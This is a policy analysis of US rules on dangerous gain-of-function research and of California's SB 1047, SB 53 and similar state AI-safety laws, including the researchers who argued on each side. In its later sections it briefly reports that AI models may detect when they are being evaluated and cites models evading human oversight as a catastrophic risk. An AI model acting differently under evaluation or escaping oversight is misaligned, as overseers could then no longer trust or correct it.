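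The board is less independent than the title "independent third-party review body" suggests. The agencies that fund the research will set it up, and government officials will sit on it alongside outside experts. As under P3CO, the board makes recommendations and the funding agency decides. The policy leaves unclear whether an agency could fund a project the board advised against.

The university's committee checks each funded project at least once a year. A scientist who finds that the work may have become DGOF must stop immediately and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours. Officials may treat a scientist's violation as the university's, so both can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

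Universities also face a risk under the False Claims Act, as Mondaq pointed out. Every grant will include a term making compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. That word comes from the act, which allows the government to recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share. A university's lawyers therefore have good reason to discourage a project whose status is unclear, even if the university's own committee thinks it is safe.

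### One project under the definitions

Suppose a microbiologist wants to know which mutations allow tuberculosis bacteria to survive a promising new antibiotic. The answer could help doctors choose treatments and help drug developers decide which drugs to combine. Some of the bacteria in her laboratory will almost certainly end up resistant, so she has to decide what to attest.

| Question under the policy | Reading that allows the project | Reading that stops it |
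|---|---|---|
| Does the project seek or achieve resistance? | She is seeking knowledge about resistance | The bacteria become resistant, whatever her purpose |
| Is the new antibiotic "clinically useful"? | No patient is taking it yet | Bacteria that resist it may also resist drugs already in use |
| Could society suffer "significant negative" consequences? | Other drugs would still treat the strain, and health services already deal with resistant tuberculosis | An escaped strain could spread, and the policy also counts harm from published information |
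| Do the benefits outweigh the harm? | The results could lead to better treatment | They might never reach a patient |

Taking the first and third questions together, it seems more sensible to answer them in a way that allows the work, because the feared event would have to be far worse than a few more cases of a disease that doctors already treat. But the policy's test is what "could" happen, with no minimum probability, so a cautious reviewer could decide otherwise.

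The middle category, potential DGOF, is of limited help to her because it was written for doubt about whether a listed outcome will occur, and her doubt is about whether the consequences could be serious. Both DGOF and potential DGOF require serious consequences for society, and they differ in how likely the outcome is. In her project the listed outcome, resistance, is almost certain. If the consequences could be serious, the project is DGOF and the government cannot fund it. If they could not, it belongs to neither category and needs no special review. Officials may send such projects to the board anyway, and their guidance could require this.

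The policy's thresholds are unclear for projects with less certain results. Suppose experts put the chance of resistance at one in ten. Under the policy, research "has the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", and one in ten probably qualifies. But the ban begins at a "substantial risk", which the policy does not define, and one in ten might also be substantial. The definition of potential DGOF uses the words "could potentially result" rather than "has the potential", so the "non-trivial likelihood" threshold may not apply to it.

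The required plan for reducing risk must change the experiment so that no DGOF research takes place, and the policy describes it as "not a plan on how to allow for" DGOF or potential DGOF research. Taken literally, that contradicts the rule that agencies can fund potential DGOF research after review. The policy's writers probably meant that scientists must redesign an experiment, not just add safeguards. The microbiologist could perhaps use a harmless relative of the tuberculosis bacterium, but her results might not hold for the one that causes the disease.

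She could also lose federal funding for years if she attests that her project is harmless and officials later disagree. The policy threatens that penalty both for deliberate false statements and for failing to recognise and report unanticipated DGOF research. If she declares a harmless project, she loses only some months to paperwork and review, so many scientists in her position will declare the project or choose another subject. Imperiale and Casadevall feared a similar effect from the 2014 funding pause.

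### ASM's letter and statement

The American Society for Microbiology led the organised response, writing to Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, on behalf of 40 organisations on 29 July 2025 (ASM, 2025). The signatories included the American Society for Virology, specialist societies for infectious disease and immunology, the Association of American Medical Colleges, patient groups, and tuberculosis and HIV campaign groups. No large drug company signed, and the microbiologists had no commercial ally as powerful as the software industry had been for cryptographers in the 1990s.

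The signatories said they were alarmed that NIH had halted dozens of grants, including some for tuberculosis experiments that laboratories had done safely for more than 40 years. They said that officials disagreed about what the order meant and that scientists had been left confused. They asked for "transparent, evidence-based policymaking" and more money for laboratory safety and training. They did not explicitly ask for the grants to be restored, though they plainly wanted this. Treatment Action Group, which also signed, had demanded their restoration five days earlier.

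They also argued that the suspended research was already under close review. This was a strong defence of the tuberculosis projects, which peer reviewers and university biosafety committees had approved. It was a weaker defence of the riskiest virus experiments, because federal auditors had found in 2023 that the government could not be sure it was reviewing all of them.

An appeal to Bhattacharya was unlikely to succeed. While still a professor at Stanford, he had joined the leadership of Biosafety Now, which campaigns for stricter control of research on dangerous pathogens. When the new policy came out, he presented it as fulfilling a promise he had made at his confirmation hearing, according to NIH. The NIH director in the 1970s, by contrast, had shared many of the biologists' aims and helped them keep control of their own rules.

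ASM (2026) replied to the policy on 29 July 2026, exactly a year after the letter, and this time it wrote alone. It made a narrower request, asking for clarification in several areas, and offered to help the administration write a clear and detailed oversight process. The society said that the penalties were high for rules so broad and called the line between DGOF and potential DGOF "ambiguous as written". The tuberculosis example supports the complaint about ambiguity. The society also predicted that the policy would ban "swaths of research", which is harder to assess until agencies have decided some cases.

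Neither document's requests had been met by early October 2026. After the letter, the government kept the suspensions in place and wrote a policy with a broader definition than the order's. The potential DGOF category gives some halted projects a way to resume, but there is no evidence that the letter led to it. The 2026 statement had not led to a published clarification, but it could still influence the agencies' guidance because officials must consult "relevant stakeholders" while writing it.

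### Support and criticism from other scientists

Wain-Hobson was much happier with the policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), an essay for Biosafety Now, he read it as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, as well as any revival of the 1918 flu virus. He accepted that the grey areas needed more thought, but he considered it excellent that a board would deal with them case by case, since no list could anticipate everything biologists might do. He called the section on responsibilities radical because it gives the scientist in charge the duty to recognise danger.

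He is probably right about the flu experiments, which any reasonable definition would clearly cover. But his praise for flexible review does not answer ASM's complaint, because scientists have to attest before the board sees anything and can be punished for getting it wrong.

The policy's text supports Marc Lipsitch's worry that it could prove either too loose or too strict. A cautious university could prohibit a tuberculosis project that a more permissive one would approve, and universities could disagree in the same way about a far more dangerous virus project. The board's audits of attestations should catch some wrongly approved projects, but the board will never see the projects that scientists decided not to propose.

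Gigi Gronvall goes further, charging that the policy was meant to chill the whole field of infectious disease. This is more convincing as a forecast of the policy's effect than as an account of its purpose. The 2025 suspensions did reach well beyond pandemic viruses, but officials who wanted to stop all such research would hardly have created a way to approve doubtful projects or exempted the development of essential medical products.

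In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, saw the rules for foreign research as a welcome step towards holding other countries to American standards. For research in the United States, he said the government should spend money on facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. Better laboratories would reduce accidents but would not address the misuse of published results.

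Biosecurity organisations had been ambivalent about the order since it was issued. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, welcomed parts of it in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* but warned that it threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics.

The molecular biologist Alina Chan thought the United States still lacked a proper regulator. In August 2026 she wrote in the *New York Times* that binding rules should come from "someone other than the researchers doing the work and the agencies paying for it". The Defender's *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research* quotes the essay at length. The outlet belongs to a group best known for opposing vaccines, but Chan's argument does not depend on that group. Neither the new board, which the funding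 agencies will create, nor the scientist's attestation meets her standard.

### The next deadlines and private laboratories

The agencies had until about 18 October 2026 to set up the board and until about 17 November to issue guidance to universities. They had done neither by early October. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance and another gives them 180, which would extend the deadline to mid-January 2027. NIH is working to the 120-day limit. Universities have until January to form their committees and start annual training, while NIH is rewriting the rules for their existing biosafety committees.

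Laboratories with suspended grants have to wait for both the board and the guidance. NIH confirmed in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that flagged projects would stay paused until both were in place, and that each would then go through the new process. If both arrive on time, a tuberculosis project halted in July 2025 will have lost about 16 months before the board starts to review it.

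Scientists cannot sue the government for violating the order, because its final section denies anyone a right to enforce it. A university seeking to recover its grant would need another legal ground. Treatment Action Group hinted at one when it called the suspensions "arbitrary and capricious", the phrase federal law uses for unreasoned agency decisions that courts may set aside. If NIH's own reviewers were overruled, as reported, that would be useful evidence in such a case, though courts often defer to officials on safety.

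Privately funded research remains mostly outside the ban. Universities that take federal life-sciences money must look for DGOF and potential DGOF research paid for by others and report it every year to their main federal funder. The policy urges but does not clearly require them to stop privately funded DGOF research. The government only encourages companies with no federal money to adopt similar checks, and warns that refusing may count against them if they later apply for federal funds.

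Trump's order gave the White House science office 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to develop and implement a strategy for research that receives no federal money, and to propose a law if existing powers were not enough. In July 2026 the policy still left the subject to a working group that would "explore" it.

Several bills in Congress address the research, mainly through federal grants. According to GAO, a Senate bill of February 2025 would deny federal research grants to institutions that do certain gain-of-function experiments. This could deter privately funded work at universities, because few could give up their grants, but it would not affect a company that has no federal grants. A House bill listed in LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB4729* (2025) would write the executive order into law, so a later president could not revoke it with a signature. The bill was introduced on 23 July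 2025, the month NIH's suspensions became public.

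## AI researchers and California's SB 1047, 2024

The American government controls virologists mainly through conditions on their grants. But companies train frontier AI models with their own money, so a state that wanted to restrain them needed a law. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill to do this, Senate Bill 1047. AI researchers disagreed about it in public, with some of the best-known people in the field telling legislators that it was the least they should do and others saying it would ruin university research. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

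### What the bill required

The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Lennart Heim of RAND, a research institute, told TIME that no existing system met both conditions. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", chiefly:

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
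- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Under the bill, before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety plan explaining how the model would be tested and when it would be shut down. The developer had to publish the plan, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards. A model that still posed an unreasonable risk could not be released. From 2026, the developer would also need a yearly outside audit. Safety incidents had to be reported to the state's attorney general within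 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused injury, damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. Courts could also award damages.

The bill also gave AI specialists a large part in writing the detailed rules. A state agency would update the computing thresholds and set standards for audits, but a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have to approve both. At least five members would come from the field: two academics, an AI safety expert, and one person each from industry and the open-source community. None could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

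### Ten rounds of amendments

Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August, according to the dates in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024). Many of the changes answered complaints from researchers and companies.

| Provision | Versions of spring 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million |
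| Exemption | Developers could exempt a model they judged safe before training it | None |
| Fine-tuned models | Count as new models above 25% of the original computation | Count as new models from 3×10^25 operations, if fine-tuning costs more than $10 million |
| Shutdown | Included copies held by computing companies | Only models and copies the developer controls |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
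| False statements to the state | Perjury | No perjury clause |
| State body | Frontier Model Division | Board of Frontier Models |

The "similar performance" test in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* could have covered a cheaper model that performed as well as an expensive one. The cost threshold removed that risk for small developers, but it would also have left cheap, dangerous models outside the law.

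The state's chamber of commerce pointed out a flaw in the exemption. Developers had to decide whether a model was safe enough to qualify before they trained it, when there was nothing to test. In June the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that this was confusing (*SB 1047*, 2024). The committee's remedy was to abolish the exemption, so the critics' objection led to a stricter rule that required a safety plan for every covered model.

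The perjury clause in the April version of the bill (California Legislature, *SB 1047*, 2024) caused a more heated dispute. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter claiming that software developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Although the clause punished developers for lying to the state about a model, not for failing to foresee its misuse, legislators removed it.

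The bill's hardest problem was deciding who was responsible for a model after fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, often to suit it to a particular task. Under the final text, anyone who spent enough on fine-tuning became the developer of a new model. Below that amount, the original developer remained responsible. The committee's staff doubted this would work, because a little fine-tuning can change a model a great deal. OpenAI had said that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), were enough to start changing how its models behaved. According to a leaked figure, which may be unreliable, OpenAI originally trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. A company that released its model's weights could therefore be responsible for versions that strangers had altered for a few dollars.

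The staff's answer was to let regulators adjust the threshold from 2027. The final wording may also have narrowed the developer's responsibility by accident. Read literally, its definition of a fine-tuned copy covered only copies that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune, which excluded the cheap alterations that had worried people most. A court would have had to decide whether the legislature intended that.

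### The researchers who opposed it

The most influential academic critic was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom the press often calls the "godmother of AI". On 6 August, Li (2024) argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* that nobody can predict every use of a model, so developers who feared liability would become defensive. She said that a compulsory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because nobody would build on a program that its maker could delete. She also called the thresholds arbitrary, complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes, and wrote that it would be a "death knell" for academic AI.

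Her point about the kill switch was out of date. Wiener had told an interviewer in July that developers no longer had to be able to shut down models that had left their control. The objection had been much stronger in May, when the AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta had founded for companies and universities, raised it in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. The group pointed out that developers cannot switch off a model once other people have downloaded it, and that the bill did not explain how they should comply.

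The AI Alliance had asked for three changes if the bill went ahead: an exemption that open-source developers could realistically use, duties limited to models under the developer's control, and specific exceptions for open-source work. Legislators removed the exemption, limited the shutdown rule as the alliance wanted, and added no open-source exceptions. After the bill passed, the alliance publicly supported a veto.

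Faculty and students from seven University of California campuses, including Berkeley, Los Angeles and San Diego, signed another statement, along with postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, quoted their description of the bill's benefits as "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical". The signers expected companies to release fewer open models, and they thought nobody could yet forecast AI risks or assess dangerous capabilities scientifically.

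Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, was more worried about the courts. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he imagined a developer who takes seemingly reasonable precautions and, years later, faces a jury whose views of AI have changed. The bill's final text reduced this uncertainty a little by listing factors for courts to consider, including how a developer's safety plan compared with those of its competitors. But Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, warned that this comparison could encourage companies to copy one another's methods.

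Ng's broader complaint was that the bill regulated a technology when it should have regulated applications. Regulating applications is sensible for most AI products, since the same model can write advertisements or help choose whom to hire. It is harder in the worst cases, because a terrorist who uses a model to design a weapon will not report that use to a regulator.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and cofounder of the software company Databricks, predicted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* that if the bill passed, foreign open-source models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American models within a year. Three of the top six open models already came from China, according to a ranking he had helped to create. The ranking shows that the competition was real, but also that Chinese developers were catching up without the bill.

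In September, Stoica and two Berkeley colleagues, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, were listed first among the signatories of an open letter, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*. The list had 228 entries, at least four of them duplicates. Only about 21 people gave a university as their affiliation, and most of the rest were founders, investors and engineers. One of them, Jeffrey Quesnelle of the AI company Nous Research, compared the bill to the encryption controls of the 1990s. The comparison is fair in that both could discourage people from publishing. However, cryptographers had needed the government's permission to export their code, whereas an AI developer under SB 1047 would have decided for itself whether to release a model and been accountable for the decision afterwards.

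### The researchers who supported it

The day after Li's essay appeared, four professors wrote to California's legislative leaders and the governor in support of the bill. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work that modern AI depends on. Stuart Russell of Berkeley had co-written the field's standard textbook. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, was known for founding Creative Commons, which helps people share their work freely, so he was unlikely to oppose openness.

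They called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology" and said it created no licensing system. Developers would assess the risks themselves, and the largest had already promised to do much of what the bill required. They also said sandwich shops faced more regulation than AI systems that could cause a catastrophe.

All four also signed the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, which had 81 signatories. More than a third of them, 28, were at Berkeley, whose professors led the campaign for a veto. The signatories included 37 doctoral students, as well as lawyers, philosophers and a physicist. Neither list is a representative sample, because people chose whether to sign and the organisers chose whom to ask, but together they show that academics did not oppose the bill as a group.

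The academics' letter answered the complaint about immature science by pointing to an international summit in Seoul, where companies had already agreed to test their models for severe risks and to hold back any that they could not make safe enough. If the science was good enough for those promises, the letter argued, it was good enough for a law that let developers choose their own methods. This is a strong reply to anyone who wanted no testing requirement at all, but a weaker one to Ng, because a company risks much less by promising to use the best tests available than by facing a lawsuit over whether those tests were reasonable.

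On 9 September at least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies published a third statement. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that they included Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, and Robert Keele, head of legal affairs at Elon Musk's company xAI. The employees thought the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers. OpenAI opposed the bill.

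### Would it have been a "death knell" for academic AI?

Li conceded in her essay that academic models fell below the threshold. To estimate roughly how far below, suppose that a good AI chip in 2024 performed 4×10^14 useful operations a second in practice, and that a university laboratory had 256 of them, a generous supply.

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

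69 million ÷ 256 = about 270,000 hours, or roughly 31 years

The same laboratory would have needed about nine years to reach the fine-tuning threshold. The bill probably also excluded public universities, because it defined a developer as an individual or a non-governmental body. Li had anticipated the objection, arguing that academia would come under the rules if governments gave it far more computing power. But a university that could spend $100 million on training one model could presumably also afford a safety plan and an audit.

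The bill also offered academics access to CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The state would have tried to place it within the University of California, but the legislature would still have had to fund it.

The indirect claim is much more serious. University researchers depend on open-weight models that companies have paid to train, and they often need to examine or change a model's inner workings, which they cannot do if they can only query it over the internet. Gonzalez said that such models were essential even for research on AI safety. Meta, which had released the widely used Llama models, warned legislators that the bill would discourage it from releasing more. A cautious company lawyer might well have advised against further releases, because it was unclear who would be responsible for altered copies.

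However, the loss would have been limited to very large future models. Opponents admitted in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* that the bill would not ban any existing open-source model, though they expected it to phase out open models near the frontier. Companies could have kept releasing smaller models without any new duties. They could also have released models covered by the bill that posed no unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

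The 81 academics accepted that the bill might make companies hesitate to release open-weight models. They thought this was right, because nobody can recall such a model after its release. They noted that researchers in other fields sometimes judge work too dangerous to do. Many of the 81 used open models every day, so fewer releases would have hindered their own work.

"Death knell" was therefore a large exaggeration. The more plausible fear was that academics would fall further behind companies because they could no longer study models close to the best ones. How much further would have depended on how companies responded to the law, which is unknown because the governor vetoed the bill.

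### Commercial interests on both sides

Several of the academic critics also had businesses. Li had founded World Labs, an AI start-up that had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). Its investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had set up a website urging citizens to oppose the bill. The author note beneath Li's essay described her as a computer scientist and did not mention World Labs.

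Stoica and Zaharia signed the veto letter as Berkeley professors. Both had also helped found Databricks, and Stanford HAI lists Zaharia as the company's chief technology officer. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, signed as a professor at New York University but was also Meta's chief AI scientist. These jobs were public knowledge, but a governor's aide who glanced at the top of the letter would have seen three professors from a public university and no mention of their companies.

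Ng defended the critics' motives in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, his letter to readers after the veto. He wrote that many of the bill's opponents had worked to make AI responsible and safe long before generative AI became popular. Li had said she was not against regulating AI and had offered to help Wiener write a better bill.

Their academic and commercial interests both favored open models, which makes it hard to tell how much each one mattered. Databricks helped its customers adapt open models, including Llama, and the professors' students used the same models for research. A smaller supply of these models would have hurt both the business and the research. Even so, readers should have been told that some defenders of open models would gain financially if the bill failed.

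Opponents made the same charge against the bill's supporters. One signatory of the veto letter claimed that supporters had set up companies to profit from the bill. The claim had some basis. Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm was one of the bill's three sponsors, and he had cofounded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. He announced in July 2024 that he would give up his shares. Critics also noted that Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire behind the center's main funder, Open Philanthropy, had invested in the AI company Anthropic. But Anthropic was hardly the force behind the campaign, since it had asked for substantial changes to the bill before it would support it.

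Academic supporters, some of whom worked at university centres for AI safety, had a milder interest of their own. They predicted in their letter that liability would lead to more research on testing and safeguards. The company employees are harder to accuse of self-interest, because those who still held shares in AI companies were asking for a law that might have reduced the shares' value.

### What Congress and the governor took from the researchers

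Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, rarely wrote to the state legislature, but she did so on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats 2024). She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the tests the bill relied on did not yet exist. She said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties, citing a paper on open models by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. She also repeated the argument about kill switches, but she supported the public computing cluster.

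On 15 August she and seven other House Democrats from California wrote to Newsom. They argued again that the science was immature, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). House Science Committee Democrats argued in another letter, to the speaker of the Assembly, that if California restricted open models, people elsewhere could still release them and Californians could still download them. This was a fair objection to any state law, but the bill would have covered every large developer doing business in California, and few could afford to leave that market.

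Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" the next day, in a statement that Longterm Wiki reproduces. She wanted a law that would let small entrepreneurs and academia, rather than big technology companies, dominate AI. The chamber of commerce publicised Li's essay, Lofgren's letter and the University of California statement together, which made its own campaign against the bill look like part of a wider scientific objection.

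Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, replied to the members of Congress in *Setting the Record Straight*. He found it surprising that legislators who could not agree on a federal law were trying to stop a state from passing one. The pressure from Washington apparently did not sway California's legislators. The state Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, and the Assembly approved it on 28 August, with 48 votes in favour according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

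Newsom had seemed undecided. In May he told an audience that it was important to respond when inventors of AI such as Hinton insisted on regulation, but he warned against chasing "a shiny object". In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's supporters that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main reasons for vetoing it were that its thresholds ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous, that it took no account of whether a system was used in risky settings, and that it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

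All three resemble arguments researchers had made. Li had called the thresholds arbitrary, Ng had wanted to regulate applications, and the University of California group had called risk forecasting unscientific. Newsom also wrote of guarding against "demonstrable risks to public safety", a phrase Lofgren had used in her letter. These similarities do not prove that he took his reasons from them, since companies and their lobbyists had been saying similar things for months.

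Newsom did not mention open-source models or the effect on university research in his veto message, though academics had pressed that argument hardest. His first reason also conflicted with what most opponents wanted. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is to regulate more developers, including some of the start-ups and universities that the bill's thresholds had protected. Wiener complained in a statement released by the California State Senate that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

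Ng thanked Li and her Stanford institute for reaching politicians, but also credited several investors and the head of Y Combinator, which had organised start-up founders against the bill. Google and Meta had lobbied against it too, and Newsom noted in his veto message that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He would have had reason to hesitate even if every professor had supported the bill. The academics probably mattered most by making it easier to present a veto as a defence of science. On the day of the veto, Newsom said he was working with Li and other researchers on new safeguards.

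## Frontier AI laws after the veto and the division among researchers, 2025–2026

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, the bill's best-known academic critic, and two others to study how California should govern the most advanced AI models. The others were Jennifer Tour Chayes, Berkeley's dean of computing, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Scott Wiener that followed much of their advice. Ten months later, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the federal government to help prepare ways to slow AI development.

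### The California working group

The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared in June 2025. It set out eight principles and took no position on any bill. People from both sides of the 2024 dispute contributed. Joseph Gonzalez, who had signed the letter asking for a veto, was a senior adviser. Ion Stoica, who had also signed the letter, reviewed the draft, as did Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had supported SB 1047.

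The group rejected two arguments that opponents had used against the bill. Some had dismissed its benefits as hypothetical because nobody had yet seen an AI catastrophe. The group replied that legislators could also rely on simulations, testing and the history of other industries, and that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. Li herself had made the second argument, calling SB 1047's thresholds arbitrary, but the report she co-led described thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools".

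On other points, the group agreed with the critics that scientists could not yet test AI models rigorously, and that policymakers should consider only the risk a model adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. It mainly proposed getting more evidence from the companies, under the motto "trust but verify". Companies would publish more about their safety practices and report serious incidents, and outside evaluators and whistleblowers would have legal protection.

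The group also thought the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because the company could not rule out that they were needed. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in a test, and new research suggested that models could often detect when they were being evaluated. Much of this evidence came from the companies' own reports, which outsiders could not fully check. The group still called the evidence on weapons, hacking and loss of control inconclusive.

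### What SB 53 kept from SB 1047

Wiener had introduced SB 53 before the report was finished, and the state Senate passed an early version by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025. In July he added rules on safety plans and reporting, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report had perhaps encouraged him to do this. The bill's wording supports this suggestion, since at least two of the findings that open the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) repeat the group's principles almost word for word.

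The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. But most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

| SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|
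| Publish a safety plan and follow it | Kept for large developers |
| Test models before release | Large developers publish summaries of their own risk assessments, but the law prescribes no test |
| Protect models from theft | Large developers describe their security practices in the plan |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Kept, but with 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously hurt |
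| Public computing cluster, CalCompute | Kept as a plan, if the legislature pays for it |
| Take reasonable care, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Dropped |
| Be able to shut a model down | Dropped |
| Yearly outside audit | Dropped |
| Board of Frontier Models | Dropped; a state department recommends updates each year |
| Fines of up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |

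SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum fine for a first violation that caused harm would always have exceeded $10 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

SB 53 mainly penalizes large developers that do not follow the safety plans they write for themselves. The attorney general can sue violators. A developer can weaken its plan as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes it harder to ignore a safety commitment quietly, but it does not stop a company from making weak commitments.

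Other changes went further than the working group had suggested. An earlier version of SB 53 required a yearly independent audit, but legislators dropped the requirement even though the group had called outside evaluation a key instrument. The earlier version also let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, which now requires a new law.

The law is stronger than its predecessor in one respect. Large developers that assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight, must regularly send the state summaries of those assessments. The public cannot see these summaries.

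### Supporters and opponents of SB 53

The researchers' main complaints of 2024 no longer applied. SB 53 has no shutdown rule that would worry open-source developers, and no special rules holding a company responsible for copies of its model that others have altered. Even if a university trained a frontier model, it would face only light disclosure duties unless its revenue exceeded $500 million.

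*SB 53* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025) lists the bill's registered supporters and opponents. The University of California supported the bill, although faculty and students on seven of its campuses had opposed SB 1047. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and a laboratory at New York University also supported it. All eight registered opponents were business or trade groups, including the state chamber of commerce and the technology lobby TechNet.

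Stuart Russell, a leading supporter of SB 1047, backed SB 53 in a press release from the California State Senate. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. Li, Chayes and Cuéllar were more reserved, saying in a joint statement that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

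The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, argued that the bill would force companies to plan for speculative misuse and burden start-ups with paperwork. It also objected to a $100 million cost threshold, which the final law does not contain. The objection about start-ups is weak because the revenue test exempts companies with little revenue from most of the law. However, the same test could also exempt a well-funded company that trains a frontier model before it has anything to sell.

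### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with public support from Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. As passed, the bill would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than SB 53's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

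Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. Its SB 315 largely copies California's SB 53 but requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later Californian bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The auditor can see any material reasonably needed for the audit and must list any serious departures from the law. Companies publish a summary, and state officials can read the full audit.

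The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, and Governor JB Pritzker had signalled by 1 July that he would sign. This was a considerable change for OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In 2025 it also belonged to BSA, a software trade group that opposed a Californian bill on AI auditors because the group thought auditing was immature. The committee's account of SB 315 mentions no letter from researchers on either side.

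### SB 813 and AB 1405

In its original 2025 form, California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, offered developers some legal protection if their AI models met safety standards. Private organisations approved by the attorney general would write the standards and certify models that met them. If a certified model later injured someone, the court would presume that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

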